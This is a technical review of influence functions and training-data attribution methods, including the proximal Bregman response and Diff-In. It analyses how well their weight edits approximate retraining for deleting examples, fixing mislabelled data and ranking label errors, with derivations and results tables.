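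Warm-start retraining begins from the trained weights instead of the original random weights. In a network with many weights, the two starting points can lead to different solutions. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and trains from $(0,0)$ with squared loss. One example has input $(1,0)$ and correct target 1. The other has input $(1,1)$ and target 3, but its true value is 1. Training fits both examples exactly with the weights $(1,2)$. After we delete the wrong example, the remaining one still has zero loss, so warm-start retraining stays at $(1,2)$. Cold-start retraining from $(0,0)$ on the remaining example gives $(1,0)$, which also predicts the correct value for the deleted input.

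Practical versions of the formula add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian, as Hara and colleagues did. This is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the solution towards the current weights $\theta^s$.

If training stopped before reaching a minimum, retraining from the current weights after a deletion also continues the unfinished training. Suppose a value fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 stops at 5.25 instead of reaching the mean, 6. Deleting 20 and continuing moves the value to 2.5, a change of $-2.75$. Continuing with all five numbers would have raised it by 0.75, so the deletion accounts for $-3.5$. To exclude the effect of the extra training, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with one that the current weights already minimise.

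**Linearisation.** They replaced the network's outputs and the loss with local approximations around the current weights.

**Solver error.** They replaced the exact solution of the resulting equations with the iterative solver that Koh and Liang had used.

For each network, they deleted 20 examples one at a time. The table gives the average distance between the network's outputs before and after each step. Output sizes differ between networks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

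| Network | Data | Warm start | Pull towards current weights | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer, Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected | FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
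| VGG13 | MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small language model | Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Linearisation and solver error were negligible except in the language model, where they were still much smaller than the other three parts. On CIFAR-10, linearisation contributed at most 0.001 and solver error at most 0.073, while the pull towards the current weights contributed 4.4 to 6.5 and non-convergence 2.9 to 6.0.

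The size of the warm-start part conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that warm-start and cold-start retraining give similar results. Bae and colleagues suggest that earlier tests reduced the difference by using strong weight decay or training until convergence, which is not how people usually train networks.

### The response that the formula estimates

With the warm start, the penalty and the replacement loss in place, what remains is a precise target, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For a deleted example $z$, it is the set of weights that minimises

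$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell_z(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they are now, the middle term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the last term is the pull towards the current weights. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which a convex function rises above its tangent line. Here the function is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the network's outputs, and the tangent touches it at the current outputs, so $D_i$ is zero when the outputs do not change.

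For a classifier trained on the negative log probability of the label, the label cancels out of $D_i$. If $p^s_c$ is the current probability of class $c$ and $p_c$ the new one, what remains is

$$D_i=\sum_c p^s_c\,\log\frac{p^s_c}{p_c}.$$

Minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the network's own current predictions instead of the labels. The formula estimates what would happen if the network fitted one example less well and otherwise changed as little as possible.

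In the five-number example stopped at 5.25, with no damping, deleting 20 gives a response of 1.56, while the influence formula gives 2.30. The difference is linearisation error, which is large here because the deleted number is a fifth of the data. Deleting one image among thousands barely changes the curvature, which helps explain the near-zero linearisation errors in the table.

On MNIST, the researchers compared the influence estimates with each target for five networks. The rank correlation was between $-0.08$ and 0.12 for cold-start retraining, between $-0.51$ and 0.58 for warm-start retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the response function. In another test, they continued training once with the example and once without it, and used the difference between the two runs as the target. The correlations on four data sets were between 0.52 and 0.75, and on each data set the correlation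 was higher than for ordinary warm-start retraining. This supports their view that much of the mismatch came from the extra training.

### Finding wrong labels and editing weights

Bae and colleagues argue that this target is good enough for the usual applications of influence functions, including finding mislabelled examples. They tested this by giving random labels to 10% of the training examples in a subset of MNIST and ranking the examples by self-influence, computed from the response function. Checking the first 20% of the ranking found over 80% of the wrong labels, and ordinary influence estimates did about as well. They compared the methods only with checking examples at random, so the test doesn't show whether either method beats ranking by loss.

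*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence scores on a harder search problem in language models. The researchers removed every training sentence with a certain property, such as a pronoun like "himself" that refers back to the subject, and trained a second model on the rest. They used it to check that the full model had learned the pattern from the removed sentences, then tested whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property, so deleting the highest-scoring examples might leave many of the responsible sentences in place.

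The target is a weaker basis for a weight edit than for a ranking. In the two-weight example, the model fits the wrong label exactly, so the gradient on that example is zero and the formula gives no edit, although cold-start retraining would remove the error completely. Real networks rarely fit every label exactly, so a mislabeled example may keep a small gradient that is still larger than those of the clean examples, which is enough to rank it near the top. The edit computed from that gradient can still be far too small, because damping limits how much the inverse Hessian can enlarge it.

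The response function also describes a small correction to the current network, but repairing heavy label noise can require a large one. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew as they deleted more of the data, from 10% to 90%.

As linear estimates, influence scores may describe the early effect of a change in the data better than its effect after a long run. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) describes an experiment that gave 16 examples extra weight from partway through training until the end, with the batch order and all other random choices unchanged. The network's weights moved away from those of the ordinary run at an exponential rate, both for the language model BERT and for an image network, and influence scores became worse at predicting the change in loss as training went on.

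Some of the gap between influence estimates and retraining matters less for repairs. A developer who stopped training early to avoid overfitting has no reason to want an edit that also completes the training, so the part of the gap caused by non-convergence isn't a defect for that purpose. There is also some evidence that estimated parameter changes can approximate retraining in small networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained many networks to predict the strength of concrete, then shifted each network's parameters by differentiating through its training run with respect to the weight given to a subset of the data. This brought the networks' predictions closer to those of networks retrained without the subset. However, that calculation follows the training run, and the influence formula approximates it only for long enough runs.

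### Changing the data instead of the weights

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues, whose formula for how retraining changes the weights appeared earlier, tested another way to use an influence estimate for deletion. They adapted Deep Perturbation Learning, a method meant to improve ordinary training by slightly changing the training images along directions derived from influence estimates. The adapted method first estimates $H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the forget set. It then looks for small changes to the images such that ordinary training steps on the changed images would move the weights in the direction that retraining would. Finally, it trains the model briefly on the changed images.

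The experiments tested the method in three roles: deleting the images directly, protecting accuracy while another method deletes them, and giving another deletion method a better starting point. The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and deleted a random 5,000 of its 50,000 training images (the forget set). They used three paired seeds, each with its own trained network, forget set and retrained network for comparison, without retuning the settings between seeds.

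The deleted images had correct labels, so removing their influence should not make the model fail on them. A model trained without some randomly chosen images should classify them about as accurately as any other new images, because they come from the same population. Wu and colleagues prove that this holds on average, and in their experiments retrained networks classified 94.75% of the deleted images and 94.35% of the test images correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) likewise argues from the usual definition of unlearning that if the retrained model classifies a deleted example correctly, the unlearned model should too. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the deleted images to 20.02%, but test accuracy also fell to 20.39%, so it had damaged the network's performance in general.

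The table compares direct deletion with retraining for one seed. SalUn updates only the weights that matter most for the deleted images, and AMUN trains on slightly altered copies of those images with deliberately wrong labels. The last column averages the gaps from the retrained network in four measures: accuracy on the deleted, retained and test images, and a membership inference score.

| Network | Accuracy on deleted images | Test accuracy | Average gap from retraining |
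|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.58% | 94.39% | 0 |
| SalUn | 99.04% | 94.27% | 1.745 |
| AMUN | 99.72% | 93.47% | 3.935 |
| Best result with influence-derived changes | 100.00% | 94.53% | 4.366 |

The network still classified every deleted image correctly after training on the altered images. Wu and colleagues chose this result as the best from many settings, which favours the method. Stronger changes to the images separated the losses on deleted and retained images but also lowered test accuracy considerably. The setting that preserved accuracy changed the predictions for only one more deleted image than retained image, out of 1,024.

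Direct deletion failed the researchers' preset criteria in all three seeds. Compared with the same short training on unaltered images, the average gap was 0.063 and 0.033 points worse in two seeds and 0.011 points better in the third, where test accuracy fell by 0.33 points. The method met the criteria in one of the three seeds when used to protect accuracy, and in none when used as a starting point for AMUN. In that last use, the whole procedure took 29.5% to 35.5% longer than with the faster of two simple starting points.

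### Two errors in the code

Before running these tests, Wu and colleagues found two errors in the implementation. The code computed the image changes on randomly cropped, flipped and normalised copies but added them to the original images, so when a copy was flipped, a change meant for the left edge landed on the right. The method was also supposed to change the labels slightly, but the changes were so small that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic left the labels unchanged. Any effect in an earlier test of label changes alone must therefore have come from the accompanying training.

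The results above come from the corrected image calculation, so the cropping and flipping error does not explain the failure, but a weakness in the solver might. The remaining error in the equation for $H^{-1}g$ was 98.5% of its starting size after 20 steps of conjugate gradients and 98.0% after 80. The image changes computed after 20 and 80 steps also pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.219. The study is therefore evidence against the direction this code computes, and a well-converged influence direction might do better. Bae and colleagues had found little solver error, but they ran their solver for 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

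A smaller check on Tiny ImageNet was inconclusive for direct deletion. The released evaluation code skipped the normalisation used in training, which cut the original network's accuracy from 57.59% to 12.28%.

None of the runs deleted mislabelled examples, for which retraining should have a different result. A network retrained without them should usually predict their true classes, so accuracy on the deleted images should fall when measured against the wrong labels and rise when measured against the correct ones. A test of whether deletion repairs the model needs both measurements, along with test accuracy.

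## Diff-In: adding up an example's influence over training

Wu and colleagues' solver had made almost no progress on the inverse Hessian equation when it stopped. Diff-In, which Tan and colleagues published in August 2025, avoids that equation. Like Hara and colleagues' method, it follows the difference between training with an example and training without it, but it needs only about five checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It also estimates the example's influence on the parameters, so the estimate can be used to edit a model directly.

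### From one step to the whole run

Let $d_t$ again be the weights of the run without example $z$ minus those of the ordinary run, after $t$ steps. Both runs start from the same weights, so the final difference is the sum of its changes:

$$d_T=\sum_{t<T}D_t,\qquad D_t=d_{t+1}-d_t=-\eta_t\,(g'_t-g_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient in the ordinary run, $g'_t$ is the gradient in the run without $z$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Nobody carries out the run without $z$, so $g'_t$ is unknown. Tan and colleagues approximate the gap between the gradients with a Taylor expansion, which does not require a convex loss. Their Lemma 4.1 gives

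$$\hat D_t=\sum_{k\le t}a_{t,k}\bigl(H_k\,g^z_k+H^z_k\,g_k\bigr),\qquad a_{t,k}=-\frac{(\eta_t\eta_k)^2}{n},$$

where $H_k$ and $g_k$ are the Hessian and gradient of the batch at step $k$, and $H^z_k$ and $g^z_k$ are those of $z$ alone. The product $H_kg^z_k$ describes how the batch's gradient changes when the weights move along the gradient of $z$. The product $H^z_kg_k$ describes how the gradient of $z$ changes when the weights move along the batch's gradient.

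Each product comes from a finite difference, the change in a gradient after a small move:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the average gradient is $-0.75$ at 5.25 and $-0.74$ at 5.26. Dividing the change of 0.01 by the distance of 0.01 gives the correct curvature, 1. For a network, the same estimate takes two gradient calculations.

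### Five checkpoints instead of the full history

Summing over every pair of steps would take time proportional to $T^2$, so Tan and colleagues make three shortcuts. They keep only the last term of each inner sum and multiply it by $t$:

$$\hat D_t\approx-\frac{t\,\eta_t^2}{n}\bigl(H_t\,g^z_t+H^z_t\,g_t\bigr).$$

Diff-In then adds up these changes at only $m$ evenly chosen checkpoints, usually five. It also replaces the original training batch with a random batch of 2,048 images for ImageNet and 512 examples elsewhere.

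The Diff-In paper tested the first shortcut by comparing different ways of sampling the inner sum for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It scored each by the cosine similarity between the estimated change at $t=37$ and the change found by retraining, and judged the last term alone to be satisfactory. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this test does not show whether an edit would be the right size.

The number of checkpoints made little difference when the task was to rank examples. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 20% of the answers were made wrong and the problems were ranked by self-influence. The first 30% of the ranking contained 91.9% of the errors with three checkpoints and 92.2% with either five or fifty.

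Five checkpoints also need little storage. For the small MNIST network whose full history took 38.64 GB, five copies of the weights would take about 6.2 MB.

Diff-In took about as long to run as TracIn when Tan and colleagues scored 12 million image-caption pairs using only the last layer of the image encoder. Their timing table lists 16.22 hours for Diff-In, 15.94 for TracIn and 3.22 for a version of Diff-In that uses only the final checkpoint. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 59.2 minutes for Diff-In and 10.2 minutes for the final-checkpoint version on the same 12 million pairs, and they don't explain the difference.

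### Momentum and Adam

Optimizers with momentum step along a running average of recent gradients, so one example's gradient affects several later steps. For these, Tan and colleagues print

$$\hat D_t=\sum_{k<t}\alpha_{t,k}\Bigl[\sum_{q<k}H_q\sum_{e<q}\alpha_{q,e}\,g^z_e+\sum_{q<k}H^z_q\sum_{e<q}\alpha_{q,e}\,g_e\Bigr],$$

$$\alpha_{t,k}=\frac1n\Bigl(\prod_{k<a<t}\eta_a\beta\Bigr)\eta_k(1-\beta).$$

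The momentum weight $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients decay in the average, and $\alpha_{t,k}$ is meant to measure how much the gradient from step $k$ still contributes at step $t$.

Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Tan and colleagues treat Adam as momentum with a separate learning rate for each weight, and they take those rates from the ordinary training run. Deleting an example would change the gradient sizes too, an effect that MAGIC includes but this formula leaves out.

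### One summed gradient for the whole forget set

The bracket in the formula is linear in the deleted example. For a forget set $S$ with summed gradient $g^S_t$ and summed Hessian $H^S_t$,

$$\sum_{z\in S}\bigl(H_t\,g^z_t+H^z_t\,g_t\bigr)=H_t\,g^S_t+H^S_t\,g_t.$$

An editing method can therefore treat the forget set as a single large example. At each checkpoint, it needs to compute the forget set's summed gradient and the batch gradient, each at two nearby points.

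Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 have wrong labels. With five checkpoints and batches of 512, the edit takes about 105,000 single-image gradients, roughly as many as two epochs of training. Deleting the images one at a time would take about 26 million gradients, because each image would need its own pass over the batch.

Like a sum of influence formulas, the result treats each deletion as if all the other bad examples stayed in the data.

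### Expanding the two runs directly

Tan and colleagues leave the proof of their lemma to supplementary material, but expanding the two runs gives an independent check. Suppose every step uses all $n$ examples, and the run without $z$ leaves out its gradient but still divides by $n$, as in the recursion of Hara and colleagues. At the first step both runs have the same weights but different gradients, because only the ordinary run includes $z$:

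$$g'_0-g_0=-\frac1n\,g^z_0.$$

Both gradients then change as training proceeds. A step in the ordinary run changes its gradient by about $-\eta_kH_kg_k$. In the run without $z$, the Hessian and the gradient both lack the share that $z$ contributes, so the change is about

$$-\eta_k\Bigl(H_k-\frac1nH^z_k\Bigr)\Bigl(g_k-\frac1ng^z_k\Bigr).$$

Subtracting one change from the other, and dropping the term with $1/n^2$, shows that each step adds $\frac{\eta_k}{n}(H_kg^z_k+H^z_kg_k)$ to the gap between the gradients. Adding up these changes and multiplying the gap by $-\eta_t$ gives

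$$D_t\approx\frac{\eta_t}{n}\,g^z_0-\frac{\eta_t}{n}\sum_{k<t}\eta_k\bigl(H_k\,g^z_k+H^z_k\,g_k\bigr).$$

The sum contains the same bracket as Lemma 4.1, with the same sign, but the lemma lacks the term $\frac{\eta_t}{n}g^z_0$, which is the example's gradient at initialisation multiplied by the learning rate over $n$. Tan and colleagues correctly note that removing an example does not affect the initial weights. However, removal does affect the initial gradient, and setting that effect to zero gives the printed formula.

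The missing term is the largest one early in training. It is proportional to the learning rate, while the terms in the sum are proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Earlier work includes a term of this kind. *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much removing an example would change the loss on the other examples. The estimate multiplies $\frac{\eta_t}{n}g^z_t$ by the average gradient of the other examples and sums the products over training. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) expands training in a Taylor series and derives an unlearning step that depends only on the initial weights.

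### Four versions of the coefficient

The square in the lemma's coefficient, $-(\eta_t\eta_k)^2/n$, is probably a misprint. Direct expansion gives $-\eta_t\eta_k/n$, and the checkpoint formula agrees with it. That formula should follow from the lemma by setting $k=t$ and multiplying by $t$, which would give $-t\eta_t^4/n$, but it contains $-t\eta_t^2/n$ instead. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two differ by a factor of 100.

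The paper is also inconsistent about how to scale the sum over checkpoints. Estimating a sum over $T$ steps from $m$ checkpoints requires multiplying the checkpoints' sum by $T/m$, but the printed formula multiplies by $1/m$ and the printed algorithm doesn't rescale at all. The paper defines $T$ as a number of iterations but elsewhere gives its default value as 50 epochs.

Tan and colleagues write that the momentum formula reduces to the lemma when $\beta=0$. But if an empty product counts as 1, the formula gives a positive coefficient, divided by $n^2$ instead of $n$.

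Most of these discrepancies matter little for finding wrong labels, but for an edit they determine how far the weights move.

### The formula on five numbers

The five-number model illustrates the effect of the missing term. After the three steps traced earlier, with a learning rate of 0.5, the ordinary run is at 5.25 and the true difference is $-3.29$.

Every second derivative is 1, so the bracket is the gradient of the outlier, 20, plus the average gradient. It equals $-26$, $-20$ and $-17$ at the three steps. The lemma multiplies these values by a negative coefficient, so its estimate is $+1.69$. An edit using this estimate would move the fitted value from 5.25 to 6.94, towards the outlier. If we use the checkpoint formula's coefficient and treat every step as a checkpoint, the estimate is $+2.7$.

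Restoring the missing term adds $0.1\times(-20)=-2$ at each step. The estimated changes are then $-2$, $-0.7$ and $+0.3$, which total $-2.4$. This total has the right sign and about three quarters of the right size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten steps, the restored formula gives $-0.377$, and the true difference is $-0.381$.

The restored formula still fails in longer training. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate is $+0.68$, while the true difference is $-3.51$. The correction terms accumulate because the expansion leaves out the fact that the two runs separate more slowly as the distance between them grows. The approximation holds only while the sum of the learning rates, multiplied by the curvature, stays well below 1. Ordinary network training far exceeds this limit in the directions of highest curvature. Hara and colleagues' recursion avoids the problem by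 updating the difference at every step, but it requires the full training history.

The printed formula also distorts the direction of an edit. Near the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the bracketed expression is close to $H_tg^z_t$. In the earlier two-weight example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, retraining moves the flat weight a hundred times as far as the steep one, but the printed formula reverses this ratio. Changing the formula's sign would not correct the ratio.

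The results that Tan and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Their estimates correlate positively with the effects of retraining, and their edits raised the accuracy of networks trained on wrong labels. The experiments may have used a different sign, or code that includes the missing term. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists no code, model or data set with the paper. The direct expansion shows that the printed lemma is incomplete, but it is unclear which formula produced the published numbers.

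### A polynomial error bound

Tan and colleagues also bound the distance between their estimate and exact leave-one-out retraining. Suppose that no gradient is longer than $G$, no curvature exceeds $\Lambda$ and the learning rate is at most 1. Let $C$ be the farthest the weights move from their starting point when training on any subset of the data. Then the error is at most

$$2T^2(T+1)\,\Lambda C+\frac{T^2}{n}\,G.$$

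This bound grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps, whereas the bound of Hara and colleagues grows exponentially. Tan and colleagues present the difference as evidence that their method accumulates less error.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. Both runs stay within $C$ of the same starting point, so their weights differ by at most $2C$, and an estimate of zero is off by no more than that. With $\Lambda=1$ and 10,000 steps, the bound allows an error about a trillion times as large. The missing terms add up to at most $TG/n$, which is less than the bound's second term, so the bound could hold for the printed formula even though the formula lacks its main term.

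Polynomial growth isn't an advantage for moderate run lengths either. With $\gamma\Lambda=0.1$, the value used earlier for the exponential bound, the exponential factor is about 22,000 after 10,000 steps, far below $T^3=10^{12}$, and it overtakes $T^3$ only after about 125,000 steps. This comparison leaves out the constants in front of the bounds, which differ. The bound Tan and colleagues gave for their simpler 2023 estimate grows only in proportion to $T$.

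Tan and colleagues offer practical evidence that the error stays small. They used Diff-In to select part of ImageNet after training for 50, 100 or 200 epochs, and networks trained on the selected images reached 61.7%, 61.4% and 62.4% accuracy, respectively. Longer training did no harm here, but a good ranking is enough to select images, even if the estimated weight changes are inaccurate.

### Correlation with leave-one-out retraining

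Tan and colleagues tested how accurately each method estimates a training image's influence on validation loss, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs. For each method, they took the 30 training images with the highest scores, retrained without each one in turn, and computed the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual effects. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a method that underestimated every effect a thousandfold could still score 1.

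They also used the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions for groups of training examples. *TRAK* (2023) introduced this score along with an attribution method, also called TRAK. To compute the score, an evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output on a test example. The evaluator then predicts each output by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, so it depends only on how the subsets rank. It is usually averaged over many test examples.

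The table gives both measures. TRAK and TracIn have no leave-one-out figures because they do not estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SGD | Leave-one-out correlation, Adam | Datamodeling score, SGD | Datamodeling score, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence formula | 0.328 | 0.357 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| EK-FAC | 0.354 | 0.389 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| TRAK | – | – | 0.240 | 0.237 |
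| TracIn | – | – | 0.187 | 0.172 |
| Recursion of Hara and colleagues | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| Data value embedding | 0.629 | 0.633 | 0.214 | 0.206 |
| Diff-In | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.271 | 0.264 |

Diff-In does best on both measures with both optimizers. The methods that follow the course of training do much better than the influence formula, which suggests that the training path matters more here than the curvature at the end of training.

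Diff-In's lead over the recursion of Hara and colleagues is less certain. A single correlation of 0.752 on 30 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.87, which includes the recursion's 0.665. Tan and colleagues averaged over five runs, which narrows the interval if the runs are independent. But they tested each method on the images it had scored highest, so the correlations come from different images. Their figures for the recursion are also puzzling, because they write in the same paper that it was too slow to run and that they used data value embedding instead.

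The 30 highest-scoring images are also the easiest to test, because their effects are the most likely to stand out from the random variation between training runs. A correlation of 0.752 among them is therefore weak evidence about the other 49,970 images.

Diff-In's datamodeling score of 0.271 is low. If the predicted and actual outputs were roughly normally distributed, Diff-In would put about 59% of pairs of subsets in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the retraining may account for part of the low score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the score with the expected output over the randomness of training and derives corrections for the noise that remains in practice. If noise made up half the variance of the retrained outputs, even a perfect method would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71. A correction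 would raise every method's score but would not widen the relative differences between them.

MAGIC reached a rank correlation of 0.96 in a nearly identical test, but with a smaller network and on CIFAR-10. The figures are not directly comparable, but they show that much higher scores are possible when training is smooth and the derivative is exact.

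## How near Diff-In's edits come to retraining

Tan and colleagues tested whether an edit can remove the effect of thousands of wrong labels at once, which a good correlation with retraining on 30 single images doesn't show. They trained models on data with 20% of the labels wrong, edited the weights to remove that effect, and compared the test accuracy with that of models retrained on clean data.

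### The deletion test

Three of the four data sets contain photographs: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images in 200 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million images in 1,000 classes). The researchers changed the labels of 20% of the images, chosen uniformly at random. They then trained a ResNet-18 on each of the two smaller sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The fourth set, GSM8K, contains math word problems that people wrote and that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). In one, 16 people equally share four batches of two dozen cookies. The correct answer is 6 cookies each, and a corrupted copy might give 9. Tan and colleagues changed 20% of the answers in this way and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, on the altered set. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original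 weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so the edit had to change only the added weights.

The edit adds up every wrong example's estimated influence on the parameters and applies the total to the trained weights, with no further training. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so they could give each method the exact list. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets.

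| Model | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-1K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy data | 70.7% | 39.7% | 61.3% | 81.7% |
| Influence formula | 70.4% (−0.09) | 38.2% (−0.25) | 64.3% (0.26) | 82.5% (0.08) |
| MC-IF | 71.1% (0.12) | 40.3% (0.10) | 65.1% (0.33) | 84.1% (0.23) |
| SSSE | 71.9% (0.35) | 41.5% (0.30) | 67.2% (0.51) | 85.7% (0.38) |
| Diff-In | 73.6% (0.85) | 42.9% (0.53) | 68.3% (0.60) | 89.9% (0.77) |
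| Clean retraining | 74.1% | 45.7% | 72.9% | 92.3% |

Diff-In did best on all four datasets, closing 53% to 85% of the gap. SSSE, which takes one Newton-like step with the empirical Fisher matrix, closed 30% to 51%. Diff-In beat SSSE by 4.2 points on GSM8K but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet, where both methods fell more than four points short of clean retraining.

For CIFAR-100, Tan and colleagues give Diff-In's accuracy as 73.6% in their table but 72.6% in their text. The lower figure would reduce the share from 0.85 to 0.56. The table is probably right, because the paragraph that gives 72.6% also puts Diff-In 1.7 points above SSSE and about 0.5 below retraining, and both differences fit 73.6%.

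Even with the right figure, the share of 0.85 is uncertain, because wrong labels lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 3.4 points relative to clean retraining and the results table gives no spread between runs. If the edited network's true average were half a point lower and the retrained network's half a point higher, the share would be 0.62. The gaps on ImageNet and GSM8K are over ten points, so variation between runs would change those shares less.

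The influence formula made the model worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This could be partly because the formula's edit is too small when a large group is deleted. But with 20% of the data deleted, and equal curvature in the deleted and remaining data, the edit is only a fifth too small and should still have closed much of the gap. The larger errors must therefore come from something else, most likely from approximating the inverse Hessian of a network that is not at a minimum.

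*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) introduced MC-IF for Bayesian models, which consist of many sampled sets of weights instead of one. MC-IF shifts every set by the same amount, calculated from the influence formula with the gradients and the Hessian averaged over the sets.

MC-IF averages over sets of weights, so with a single set it becomes the influence formula. The ResNets and the language model in this test are not Bayesian, so it is unclear why MC-IF beat the formula by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The main text of the Diff-In paper doesn't explain how the researchers adapted the method. MC-IF also fell well short of retraining in tests on Bayesian models, which it was designed for. When Fu and colleagues used it to delete 3,000 correctly labelled images of one CIFAR-10 class from a small Bayesian network, the network's error on those images rose from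 18.9% to 31.1%, compared with 46.7% after retraining.

The comparison is missing two stronger rivals. One is Hara and colleagues' recursion, which came second to Diff-In in the correlation test and estimates a change for every weight. Tan and colleagues left it out because it took more than 100 seconds per small image. Running it forwards for the whole forget set at once would be no faster than retraining, but it would show how much accuracy Diff-In loses by using five checkpoints. They also left out EK-FAC, arguing that it makes the influence formula faster but not more accurate, although it scored slightly higher than the formula in their correlation test.

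For GSM8K, an even simpler comparison is with the original Llama model. All the effect of the wrong answers is in the added LoRA weights, so discarding those weights removes it completely, along with whatever the model learned from the correct answers. The results don't include the original model's accuracy, so they don't show how much of the 89.9% depends on keeping the fine-tuning.

### What clean retraining leaves out

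Clean retraining deletes the wrongly labelled images, so it trains on only 80% of the data, which lowers its accuracy. In the same paper's experiment on choosing smaller training sets, networks trained on all the images with correct labels reached 78.1% on CIFAR-100, 49.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 76.4% on ImageNet. Networks trained on a random 80% of those images reached 74.1%, 45.7% and 72.9%. Clean retraining gave the same figures, as expected, since deleting randomly chosen errors leaves a random 80% of the images, all correctly labelled.

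So even a perfect deletion would leave accuracy 3.5 to 4 points below that of a model trained on the same images with the right labels. Measured against that model, Diff-In's edit regained 39% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, 33% on Tiny-ImageNet and 46% on ImageNet.

The higher ceiling applies when someone knows the correct labels. An edit could then replace each wrong label with the right one, as Zhu and Cangelosi proposed for the influence formula, and keep the images in the data. Diff-In could do this by subtracting the estimate for the corrected example from the estimate for the mislabeled one, but Tan and colleagues did not try it.

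### Finding the wrong labels

In a separate experiment with the same noise rate, Tan and colleagues used influence scores to rank all the training examples, then counted how many of the wrong labels appeared in the first 20% to 70% of the ranking.

The Diff-In paper calls its measure precision, which usually means the share of flagged examples that are really wrong. But its formula divides the number of errors found by the number of errors in the data, which is usually called recall. *f-INE* uses the name recall for the same kind of test on MNIST. The random baseline's score rises from 20% to 70% as the selection grows, whereas its precision in the usual sense would stay at 20%. On GSM8K, Diff-In found all the errors in the first 70% of the ranking, but only about 29% of the problems in that selection were wrong.

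The table shows the share of errors found in the first 20% of each ranking. This cutoff selects as many examples as there are errors, so recall and precision are equal. DataInf and GEX are two other influence estimators.

| Ranking | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-1K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Training loss | 28.7% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Influence formula | 42.2% | 21.1% | 19.1% | 67.2% |
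| EK-FAC | 42.8% | 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.1% |
| DataInf | 45.2% | 26.9% | 21.7% | 68.5% |
| GEX | 80.0% | 72.7% | 23.1% | 77.2% |
| TracIn | 79.5% | 76.3% | 46.4% | 78.4% |
| Data value embedding | 81.3% | 82.0% | 44.8% | 80.1% |
| Diff-In, validation influence | 84.3% | 87.9% | 47.2% | 85.8% |
| Diff-In, self-influence | 91.4% | 88.2% | 53.6% | 86.1% |

Self-influence did slightly better than validation influence on every set, and it doesn't require a validation set with trustworthy labels. ImageNet was much harder than the other sets. The 70% of its images that Diff-In ranked most suspect contained only 81.5% of the wrong labels.

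Ranking by training loss did modestly better than chance on CIFAR-100 and GSM8K, but about the same as chance on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. This is surprising because people often use training loss to find label errors. Wrong labels usually have a high loss earlier in training, but the final loss can be uninformative because a network that has memorised them has a low loss on them. A fairer baseline would average the loss over the several checkpoints that Diff-In and TracIn both use.

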